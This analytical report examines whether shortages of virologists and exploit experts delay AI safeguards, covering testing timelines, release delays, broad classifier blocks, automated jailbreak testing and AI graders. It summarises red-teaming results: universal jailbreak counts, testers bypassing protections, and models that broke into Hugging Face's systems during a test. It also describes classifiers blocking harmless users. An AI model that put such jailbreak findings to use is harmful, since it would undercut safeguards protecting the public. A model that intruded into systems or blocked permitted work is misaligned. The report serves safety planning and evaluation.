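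Managers often add people to late projects anyway. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) cites a British study of software projects that had overrun their schedule or budget by more than 30%. About half the managers had tried to regain control by adding staff. Brooks called Brooks' law an outrageous oversimplification, though two decades later he still considered it the best rough approximation.

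The two-week training period is optimistic for safeguards work. An experienced virologist already knows the biology, but may need more than two weeks to learn how a classifier works and which details of an answer matter to an attacker. Someone who has done the same work for another developer might need only a few days.

### Where the models mislead

All these calculations treat experts as interchangeable, which is their least realistic assumption. Biology and cybersecurity experts form separate pools, so a planner should calculate W/m for each.

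Suppose the ten experts are six biologists and four exploit experts. Each safeguard still takes 600 hours, from one pool or the other.

| Three safeguards at once | Biology pool, at least | Cyber pool, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two in biology, one in cybersecurity | 13.3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| One in biology, two in cybersecurity | 6.7 weeks | 20 weeks |
| All three in biology | 20 weeks | No work |

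The combined calculation gives 12 weeks in every row, but the real minimum is longer each time. In the last row, the four exploit experts have nothing to do while the biologists work for 20 weeks. A planner can also overestimate the time by counting a cybersecurity project as competition for virologists and expecting a delay that doesn't happen.

A pool can be as small as one person. Suppose ten biologists share the work on three biology safeguards, but each safeguard needs 90 hours from the only available specialist in a particular toxin. At 15 hours a week, the specialist needs 18 weeks for all three, while the calculation for the whole pool still gives 12. Hiring 20 more virologists wouldn't shorten the specialist's 18 weeks. Other shared resources, such as a secure room, can also delay the work. *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (Garey and Graham, 1975)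 extends the earlier model to tasks that need other resources as well as a free worker.

The queueing formula also assumes a single server, so it suits a lone specialist, or a pool that works on one project at a time. It greatly overstates the wait for a short question that any of ten experts could answer. When the ten experts are busy 90% of the time, Technion's version for several servers gives a mean wait of about two-thirds of the time it takes to answer the question, compared with nine times the answering time for a lone specialist who is equally busy.

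Fixed task lengths are another weak assumption, because red-teamers may find a flaw and the rules may then need revision. If the revision takes 60 hours and adds a week to the chain, the minimum for one safeguard rises from four weeks to five, whereas the extra hours alone would raise it only to 4.4 weeks.

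## Checking whether experts are the limiting resource

The calculations for a shared pool assume that developers are waiting for experts. Even when experts are scarce, expensive and fully booked, developers may be waiting for something else, such as computing power or a piece of software. In that case, more experts wouldn't make the safeguard ready any sooner.

### The test

Experts are a limiting resource if adding more of them would let the work finish sooner. To check this, a planner can identify the task that determines the finishing date and ask whether one more qualified person would bring that date forward.

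Suppose checking training examples takes 200 hours in total, and five experts can each give 15 hours a week. They need about 2.7 weeks, and a sixth expert would cut that to 2.2. Meanwhile, engineers are building the monitoring software, and the developer can't launch until both jobs are done.

| Time to build the software | Launch with five checkers | Launch with six checkers | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
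| 2 weeks | Week 2.7 | Week 2.2 | 3 days |
| 2.5 weeks | Week 2.7 | Week 2.5 | 1 day |
| 3 weeks | Week 3 | Week 3 | None |

In the last row, the checkers are as busy and as hard to hire as in the first, but the engineers determine the date. In the middle row, experts are the limiting resource until the sixth person arrives, and then the engineers are. The planner therefore has to repeat the test after every change to the schedule.

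The test can mislead if the extra person can't start work immediately, because the planner is then partly measuring how long training takes. It can also miss a real shortage of experts. If one set of tasks is waiting for a virologist and another is waiting just as long for a chemist, the date moves only if the developer finds both.

The test also fails when the developer has fixed the release date, because a shortage of experts then makes the safeguard cruder rather than late. The planner should instead ask whether one more expert would have improved the safeguard by that date.

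### Records to inspect

People involved in a late project often disagree about what delayed it. A developer can check their accounts against records it probably already has.

| Record | Sign that experts are limiting | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting times for expert review | A one-hour review starts a week after someone requests it, and later tasks can't begin | Reviews wait, but nothing depends on them yet |
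| Requests that experts refused | Most of the people asked had no time | They objected to the fee, had a conflict of interest or lacked permission |
| Idle engineers | Engineers stop because nobody has settled a boundary case in the rules | Engineers are waiting for computing power or a secure test environment |
| Idle experts | There are none | Experts are waiting for the model or for a working classifier |
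| Testers' use of the model | Testers run out of hours before they reach their usage limits | Testers reach their usage limits first |
| Changes to the plan | The developer drops a test because nobody can grade it | The developer drops it to meet a deadline |

No single record is enough to show that experts are the limiting resource. Long waits for review are most convincing as evidence when engineers are idle at the same time and for the same reason. Records of refusals also need to include the expert's reason, because a higher fee may persuade someone who thought the first offer too low but not someone whose employer forbids outside work.

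Developers seldom publish any of this, but outside testers sometimes publish dates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives five of them:

- October 26: SecureBio gets access to the model.
- October 30: It sends OpenAI its first findings.
- November 6: OpenAI supplies updated versions.
- November 13: SecureBio delivers its final report.
- November 17: OpenAI releases the model.

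The first findings included a gap in the safeguards. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. (Versions with the full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout.)

SecureBio's virologists questioned the model by hand, but a prepared test exposed this gap in at most four days. The updated versions arrived a week later, and another virologist at SecureBio probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI's engineers deliver them sooner. More staff might have shortened the final week of testing. That would have brought the release forward only if OpenAI was waiting for the report, and the dates don't show whether it was.

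### Time, access and money

Outside testers who spoke to the press in July 2026 complained mainly about time, model access and computing power. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, and larger tests were using more and more computing power.

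More experts would do little about a shared cap, since they would have to split it among more people, but the shorter testing time does increase the number of experts needed. If a job takes 120 expert hours and each expert can give ten hours a week, three people can finish it in four weeks, but finishing in one week takes 12. A developer that gives testers a week instead of a month can therefore create a shortage of experts, and can end it by giving them the model earlier.

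Money is a further obstacle in cybersecurity. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular test, in which models have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and EquiStamp would have to replace the flaws as software makers fixed them. The expense is partly due to a shortage of experts, since few people can find unpublished flaws. An AI model may now find some for less money, and one AI company suggested to Canal that its model could.

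Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, thinks the short testing times, limited access and expensive tests all arise because testers rely on voluntary access and so have to stay on good terms with developers. If Chan is right, a tester with twice as many biologists would still depend on the developer's goodwill for enough time to use their expertise.

### Evidence and slow laboratory work

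In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 specialists in AI, biology and policy to a roundtable in Washington. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), calls evidence the "binding constraint" on reducing risk. Participants thought tests of how much AI helps people do dangerous biology were falling behind the models. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

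This claim is about governing AI in general and doesn't identify what delayed any particular safeguard. It also doesn't rule out a shortage of people, since somebody has to produce the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists itself suggests a government testing program with more biological expertise. But some evidence, most clearly from laboratory trials, takes a long time to gather however many experts are available.

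The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, funded the largest public trial of this kind. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced the plan for an uplift trial in which novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure. The results are now public, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organization Active Site ran the trial.

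Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Apart from some safety training, their only instructions were the goal of each task. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

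In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through each procedure. Across the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, a more precise estimate would have required more participants or more time.

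Another virologist would not have shortened the eight weeks, because extra staff can't make cells grow faster and novices need time to fail and try again. The paper came out on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session. A shortage of experts might have contributed to that delay. The Frontier Model Forum had planned for an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to review the results before publication and decide when to release them. It's not clear how long the review took.

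Expert opinion could not have replaced the trial either. According to METR (2026), which helped run it, the result surprised most domain experts, so asking more of them beforehand would probably have given the wrong answer with more confidence. But experts were useful afterwards. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a review of the participants' conversations with the models found that the models often gave incorrect advice. That review appeared more than 14 months after the laboratory work ended, by which time newer models were already giving better advice.

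A trial this slow can't fit into the few days or weeks that METR estimates between the end of a model's training and its release. Developers launched four new frontier models while this one was running. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a smaller trial with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each release in between, so a release wouldn't have to wait for a trial. More staff could run more trials in parallel, but each would take about as long as before.

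### Why OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra

The delay of GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is a useful case because OpenAI explained it several times as it happened. In July, a few weeks before the company's first warning about Astra, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed the delay to a general pause after the Hugging Face incident and to extra time to make the launch safe.

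OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its later announcements give more detail. The last column of the table is inferred from the kind of work involved.

| Reason OpenAI gave | What it involved | What might have sped it up |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Finishing the security work sooner |
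| Hardened infrastructure | Isolating code that models write, restricting internet access and moving each research job to a safer environment | Infrastructure and security engineers |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of the model's reasoning and actions, at a cost of about 20% of the computing power they monitor | Engineers and computing power |
| Cyber safeguards | Training the model to refuse harmful requests, stricter settings for risky accounts and jailbreak testing | Machine learning engineers, attack testers and some exploit experts |
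| Evidence of alignment | Tests of whether the model stays within its instructions | Alignment researchers |

The list doesn't include a shortage of domain experts. OpenAI instead emphasizes "substantial engineering work", which it blames for great cost and delays to its research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. As part of the slowdown, OpenAI held back a large training run until August 28, but this may not have affected the release because the run was for future versions of Astra.

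These explanations make it very unlikely that another virologist would have changed the release date. They are weaker evidence about exploit experts, because someone who knows how attackers escape from an isolated test environment would also be good at designing one. OpenAI's experts were supervising Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system during roughly the same period. If some of them were also needed to secure the research systems, a shortage of experts could have slowed what OpenAI calls engineering work. OpenAI has not published the staffing records that would show whether this happened.

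A shortage of experts might also have affected the safeguards without delaying them. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It presented both as precautions. More exploit experts might have helped it set narrower restrictions by September 3, but even with more experts it may have preferred to watch a small group use the model first.

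The delay was also partly a choice about how much safety to require. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if abilities outpaced progress on safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. A shortage of outside experts does not easily explain why two companies that use some of the same ones reached different decisions.

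Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, soon after the first delay. The stated reason was again security.

### What developers and evaluators say

No developer appears to have said publicly that a lack of domain experts delayed a safeguard or a release. The testers in the Axios report didn't say so either.

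The closest statement is METR's, in its account of the laboratory trial, that talent rather than cost is the main barrier to running more such trials. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. But by talent, METR mostly means people who are excellent at operations, which for this trial included recruiting participants and getting ethical approval. Few virologists are trained for that. METR does expect a shortage closer to the one discussed here in future trials of whether AI helps experts design new weapons, because teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices. METR was also encouraging people to apply for jobs at Active Site, so it had a reason to emphasize the need for staff.

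METR thinks recent classifiers used as safeguards against biological and other weapons probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. This is an outsider's estimate, but it fits OpenAI's account of Astra.

The lack of public complaints is only weak evidence that experts are plentiful. A developer has little reason to announce that it can't staff its safety work, and a tester who depends on a developer for contracts may not want to admit a shortage of biologists. Still, testers were willing to criticize developers over how much time and access they were given. If a shortage of experts were their worst problem, at least one tester would probably have mentioned it.

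### Whether higher pay would end the shortage

An economist might object that a shortage of experts just means the fee is too low. If a developer can't find a virologist at $200 an hour, it should offer $1,000. The 600 hours in the sample budget would then cost $600,000, less than a third of the cost of the laboratory trial. By this argument, a company that would delay a major release rather than pay that much can't value the work very highly.

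The objection is partly right. The middle estimate of 22 available people assumes that only about 14% of those with experience of weapons or threat assessment are free when the work has to happen. Many of the rest are busy with jobs they could leave or interrupt. If higher fees doubled the share who are free, the pool would grow to 44 without any new training. This could happen within weeks, at least for people who don't need a new clearance.

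But higher pay mostly moves experts between employers. The same estimate starts with 316 people who have the right experience, and higher pay can't increase that number by next month. Even if all of them were available, only about 160 would remain after excluding those with conflicts of interest or without permission. Some would be leaving work that also protects the public, such as investigating outbreaks or testing models for a government. And if one developer hires four biologists away from another's safeguard project, its own safeguard may be ready sooner, but the other developer's may be late.

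Training new experts takes years. A biology PhD in the United States usually takes five years or more, and experience in assessing weapons threats comes after that. A student who chose the field in 2026 because of the high pay would be ready in the early 2030s, while developers now release new models every few weeks or months. Higher pay could therefore eventually end the shortage but still come too late for any release a developer is planning today.

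A developer can find out how much pay matters by offering a higher fee for a random selection of its requests and recording who accepts. If most of the additional experts come from universities or retirement, the original fee was too low. If they come from other safeguard projects, the higher fee shortens the developer's wait but delays those projects.

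## Reducing the expert hours that safeguards need

A developer that needs fewer expert hours can finish its safeguards without hiring anyone away from another project. It can reduce those hours by blocking more than necessary, automating some of the testing, reusing old tests, or having less specialized biologists work with an AI model. All of these methods leave some work for domain experts, and by Amdahl's law that work limits how much the whole process can speed up.

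### Blocking more than necessary

A developer can block all biology questions at first and work out the exceptions after release. This takes less expert time before launch because anyone can tell that a question about snake venom is about biology, while it may take a pharmacologist to decide whether the question belongs to a drug project. In the sample budget of 600 hours, blocking the whole subject first would postpone most of the 60 hours for writing rules and the 200 hours for checking training examples. About 280 hours would remain before launch instead of 540, so a developer with four weeks would need seven part-time experts rather than 14.

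Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A weaker model, first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5, answered them instead. According to Anthropic, waiting until the safeguards were more precise would have delayed general access "by weeks or months".

Anthropic had another reason for the broad block besides speed. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. Newer models could do more real scientific work, and the company worried that well-resourced attackers would use them for dangerous research. Anthropic might therefore have widened the block somewhat even with plenty of time and experts.

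After the launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use questions. On August 7, Anthropic announced that in its tests, the new classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

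Most of that improvement came from easy questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, describes the 85% as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Patients can now ask about their lab results, but Fable still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and these take the most expertise to sort. In August, Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

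For those questions, Anthropic checks the user instead. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for advanced capabilities through a verification program. Vetting applicants also takes staff time, but much of that time is probably spent confirming who they are and where they work, which doesn't require expertise in virology.

The revised classifier arrived about eight weeks after the launch, which fits Anthropic's estimate of the delay it avoided. This is only a loose check, because nobody could use Fable 5 for more than two of those weeks under the export controls, and a company that can't sell its model until the classifier is ready might work faster. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release early. It hasn't published how many experts it consulted or whether it had to wait for them.

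The burden fell mostly on people with harmless questions. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, but that figure includes everyone who never asks about biology. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reports that one of Fable 5's classifiers switched Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, to the weaker model in nearly every session, including one where he typed only "hello!".

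As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged users for requests that its biology classifier stopped before the model had written anything. The charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it didn't apply to requests that the cybersecurity classifier stopped at the same stage. Independent evaluators who tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool had the extra work of searching the logs to find out which answers came from the weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

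### Automated attack testing

Software can try large numbers of jailbreaks on a model and record which ones work. This mainly saves attack testers time, but it also reduces the hours a biologist has to spend working with them.

OpenAI used automated attacks on GPT-5.6 to find universal jailbreaks and then extended its safeguards to cover them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. It also retested the jailbreaks it had found earlier to make sure none of them worked again.

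Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Automated attacks helped confirm the improvement, but the figures don't show how much they contributed to it. OpenAI also kept its human testers, inside and outside the company, and runs a 24-hour response program for new findings.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the research organization FAR.AI, estimated the cost of such testing in *AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI tested leading models from four companies in the summer of 2026, using requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It tried 1,000 attacks that software had assembled at random and 500 that one experienced attack tester had designed. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75%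 of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each area |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each area |

The costs cover only the use of the models, not staff or the software that FAR.AI built. The figure for the last two models is a statistical lower limit. None of FAR.AI's attacks on them worked, so it can't know how much a successful one would cost, or whether these attacks can succeed at all.

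About 77% of the expert attack tester's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the expert attacks mostly made more effective use of weaknesses that the random ones had already exposed. A developer with a weak safeguard could therefore use software alone to find where the problems are, for a few hundred dollars.

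A good result is harder to interpret, because human testers may succeed where standard attacks fail, and FAR.AI left out some more expensive kinds of attack. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried harmful cyber requests on Fable 5, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But UK AISI's testers got past the protections on single questions within a few hours. Developers can automate routine testing, but one that relied on automated attacks alone would have missed what UK AISI found.

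Domain experts did a small share of FAR.AI's work. An AI model wrote the 360 requests, and experts from two outside firms checked whether 180 of them made scientific sense and whether they had an innocent use. Two experts rated each of these 180 requests. At ten minutes per rating, the review would have taken 60 hours. FAR.AI used the same requests on seven models, including three older ones. The experts disagreed more often about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industrial work can resemble an attack.

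### AI graders

Automated attacks produce far more answers than experts can read. In its first round alone, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on 40 requests for each of four models, producing 240,000 answers. At the 15 minutes per answer assumed in the sample budget, reading them would take 60,000 hours. FAR.AI instead had an AI model grade each answer on how fully it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the harmful content listed in a rubric it contained.

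To check the grader, Timm and colleagues had five members of FAR.AI's red team label 600 answers by hand. The grader and the people agreed on 89% of them. When they disagreed, the grader was usually too lenient towards the model:

| | Share of real jailbreaks that the grader missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 33% | 23–46% |
| Explosives | 27% | 17–40% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 23% | 13–37% |
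| Chemistry | 19% | 10–33% |
| Cyber | 11% | 5–24% |
| All areas | 24% | 19–29% |

The opposite mistake was rare. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes.

The grader's high miss rate in biology could affect the main results. If it missed a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, short of the 75% needed to count as universal. Using random attacks, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models in the cost comparison, including the two that did badly elsewhere. The grader's misses probably don't fully explain this. It also missed 27% of successes in explosives, enough to rule out universal jailbreaks there if the misses were random, but FAR.AI still found some. A biologist could help settle this by rereading the answers to the biology attacks that came closest to counting as universal.

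The 89% agreement doesn't show that an AI grader can replace a biologist. The attack testers who labelled the answers judged whether each was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. Both the grader and the labellers would count a detailed recipe as a success even if it could never work. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly assess accuracy.

People also mislabel answers. FAR.AI's reviewers rechecked the 84 answers on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and reversed 18 of the human labels. This raised the agreement from 86% to 89%. They didn't recheck the other 516 answers. The grader and the first labeller may both have got some of those wrong, so the true agreement could be lower.

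Rubrics can also understate a model's ability. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic concluded that the lower score didn't reflect a real loss of ability, because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that the rubric rewards. Someone had to read the answers to find this out, and a developer that trusted the score might have thought its new model was slightly safer than the old one.

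The remaining expert work is therefore checking the grader. To measure a miss rate of about one in three to within ten percentage points, a biologist would need to read about 85 answers that really are harmful. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 21 hours. The developer would have to repeat the check when it changes the grader, and probably when a new model writes in a different style.

### Tests written once and run on many models

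Experts have to write a test only once, however many models take it. The best-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped create the test's 322 multiple-choice questions. Many include images, and they cover practical laboratory problems that are hard to solve with a web search.

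SecureBio got a human score by giving virologists questions from their own subfields that they hadn't written or reviewed. They answered 22.1% correctly on average. Software can mark a model's answers, so running the test on a model takes no virologist time. If each of the 322 questions took three hours to write and review, which is a guess, the whole test took 966 expert hours. That is about 97 hours per model if ten models are tested, or about 19 if 50 are.

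Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the VCT as much more informative than two other common tests, LAB-Bench and WMDP, partly because it targets practical knowledge that people usually learn in the lab. But it still measures danger only indirectly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored in the 95th percentile of the virologists. That summer, novices with access to AI models were no more likely to complete the three main tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial than novices with only the internet. A developer with only the test scores would have expected a clearer difference.

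SecureBio's BioTIER tests safeguards instead of knowledge. It contains harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts, and a highly capable model should answer the harmless ones and refuse the high-risk ones. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. Both scores matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the high-risk prompts. Fable 5's original biology classifier would probably have done well on those and badly on the harmless ones.

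The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better in FAR.AI's tests, where none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for it. The results may differ because FAR.AI deliberately chose requests with little or no legitimate use, which are easier for a safeguard to recognize, whereas some of SecureBio's high-risk prompts may be closer to ordinary research. OpenAI may also have changed its safeguards between the two tests. Either way, a developer learns only about the kinds of question in the test, and domain experts have to choose those questions.

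#### How tests wear out

A test becomes less useful once models score higher than people. Anthropic treats a VCT score above the experts' average of 0.221 as notable, but Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and several earlier models scored above 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. When models score this high, a developer can still rank them but has no human score to help it judge what the differences mean.

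Small changes in how a developer runs the test can also matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic updated its version of the VCT in 2026 and reported scores for two models on both versions:

| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 was ahead on the old version and Mythos 5 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so the test can no longer rank its best models reliably.

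Questions and answers can also leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. For this reason, OpenAI supplemented ExploitBench with newer flaws when it tested Astra. Tests that use private data stay useful longer, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic has high confidence in two tests from Dyno Therapeutics because the genetic sequences in them are unpublished.

Some tests turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop SecureBio's test of whether a model can evade the checks on DNA orders because it is increasingly concerned that a good score doesn't mean the model's designs would work. The automatic scoring could reject some valid approaches and pass others that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. Tests of safeguards can also mislead if a developer trains its classifier on the test's own prompts, because the score will rise even if the classifier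 is no better at catching anything else.

Replacing a test that no longer challenges the best models may take scarcer experts than writing the original. A new question is useful only if a person can answer it and the best models can't, and fewer people can write such questions as models improve. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test it knew of for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold dated from May 2026. It encouraged Anthropic to develop new automated tests with outside organizations and to run larger tests with people.

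### Generalists helped by AI

If an AI model can supply the knowledge that general biologists lack, a developer can recruit from this larger pool of people for more of its tasks. The main evidence for this is a tabletop exercise that Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran with Mythos 5. Six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three teams included plant disease specialists, two of whom were world-leading experts, and the other three had general microbiologists.

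Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic concluded that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

With only six teams, this could easily be chance. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. The two results suggest that the gap between the groups is small when everyone has the model, but they can't show which group is better.

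The exercises also can't show how much the model helped, because no team worked without it. Anthropic would need to know how large the specialists' advantage was without the model before saying that the model removed it. The graders estimated the 72.5 days rather than measuring them. According to Anthropic, seven of the nine participants in the second exercise rated the task as impossible without the model, but they had just spent 16 hours relying on it.

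The task was harmless, so it is a poor guide to weapons questions. Anthropic could run it on the finished Mythos 5 because the model had no reason to refuse. For its red-teaming and uplift trials, Anthropic used an earlier version with the refusals removed, and even that version sometimes considered refusing. A generalist who checks a classifier's training examples would need a similar version, which a developer can't make available to many people.

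Generalists have so far done less well on dangerous tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to try to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help, using instructions similar to those it gave the experts. The model contributed a lot to the designs, but Anthropic reports that significant gaps left the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. Designing a weapon is harder than recognizing a dangerous request, so the fellows might have done better as reviewers.

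The exercises also relied on independent domain experts to grade the plans. A developer that hands work to generalists still needs to know whether their work is good enough. It can find out with little extra expert time by reusing decisions that experts have already made. In the sample budget, experts settle 120 boundary cases while writing the rules. The developer could give those cases, without the answers, to generalists working with AI help and see how often they reach the same decisions. If the generalists match the experts on nearly all of them, they can check most of the training examples and send only the doubtful ones to an expert.

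The models that help developers most with safeguards may also need the strictest safeguards, because a model that lets a microbiologist do a specialist's work could do the same for an attacker with similar training. Anthropic ran the exercise to find out how dangerous Mythos 5 was, and described the result as the strongest sign from any single test that the model might be near the CB-2 threshold.

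### Effect on the sample budget

The next table applies these methods to the sample budget. The savings are assumptions, chosen to be fairly optimistic. Reused tests don't appear because the budget has no separate entry for writing test questions.

| Task | Original expert hours | Expert hours left | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing how an attacker would proceed | 80 | 80 | No saving |
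| Writing the classifier rules | 60 | 60 | No saving |
| Checking training examples | 200 | 40 | Generalists with AI help check them all and pass on one in five |
| Grading test answers | 120 | 30 | An AI grader scores them all and an expert rereads a quarter |
| Safeguard red-teaming | 80 | 40 | Automated attacks replace half the sessions |
| Reviewing cases after launch | 60 | 60 | No saving |
| **Total** | **600** | **310** | |

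The total falls by almost half, and the hours due before launch fall from 540 to 250. If each expert worked ten hours a week for four weeks, the developer would need seven experts instead of 14.

However, nearly all the savings come from tasks that the larger pool of biologists could have helped with. Describing the attacker and settling the boundary cases still take 140 hours and four people from the smaller pool. Only a broad block reduces how many of these experts the developer needs before launch. It lets the developer postpone the boundary cases, so two people can do the required work in 80 hours, and the other 60 hours of work are done after launch.

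## Enlarging the pool and sharing it among developers and governments

A developer that has halved the expert hours it uses still needs a few people with rare knowledge. It usually gets some of them from outside organizations, which may also work for its rivals or advise governments. How much help it gets depends on how many experts those organizations have and how they divide the experts' time.

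### Who supplies outside experts

| Supplier | What it provides | Developers it has worked with |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Attack testers, some working alongside biosecurity or cyber experts | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| CAISI | Testing of models and safeguards, and a route to experts in other US agencies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| SecureBio | Virologists and ready-made biology tests | Anthropic, OpenAI |
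| Deloitte | Biosecurity specialists for advice and red-teaming | Anthropic |
| Irregular | Exploit experts | OpenAI |
| NNSA | Nuclear specialists with clearances | Anthropic |

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff, though many are probably machine learning researchers rather than biologists or exploit experts. CAISI is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for UK AISI, which would add £40 million a year if spread over three years.

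The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab may well recruit some of the biologists who now test safeguards, though such testing won't be its main job. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. If the lab ever assessed those models, it would be relying on their developers for support worth up to twice its government grant.

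SecureBio is one supplier that serves several developers. It tested three of OpenAI's models in 2026, and Anthropic has taken its advice on threats and runs its virology test on new Claude models. These services use very different amounts of expert time. Anthropic can run the virology test without taking a virologist away from OpenAI, but if two developers want SecureBio's virologists to question their models by hand in the same week, they have to share the virologists.

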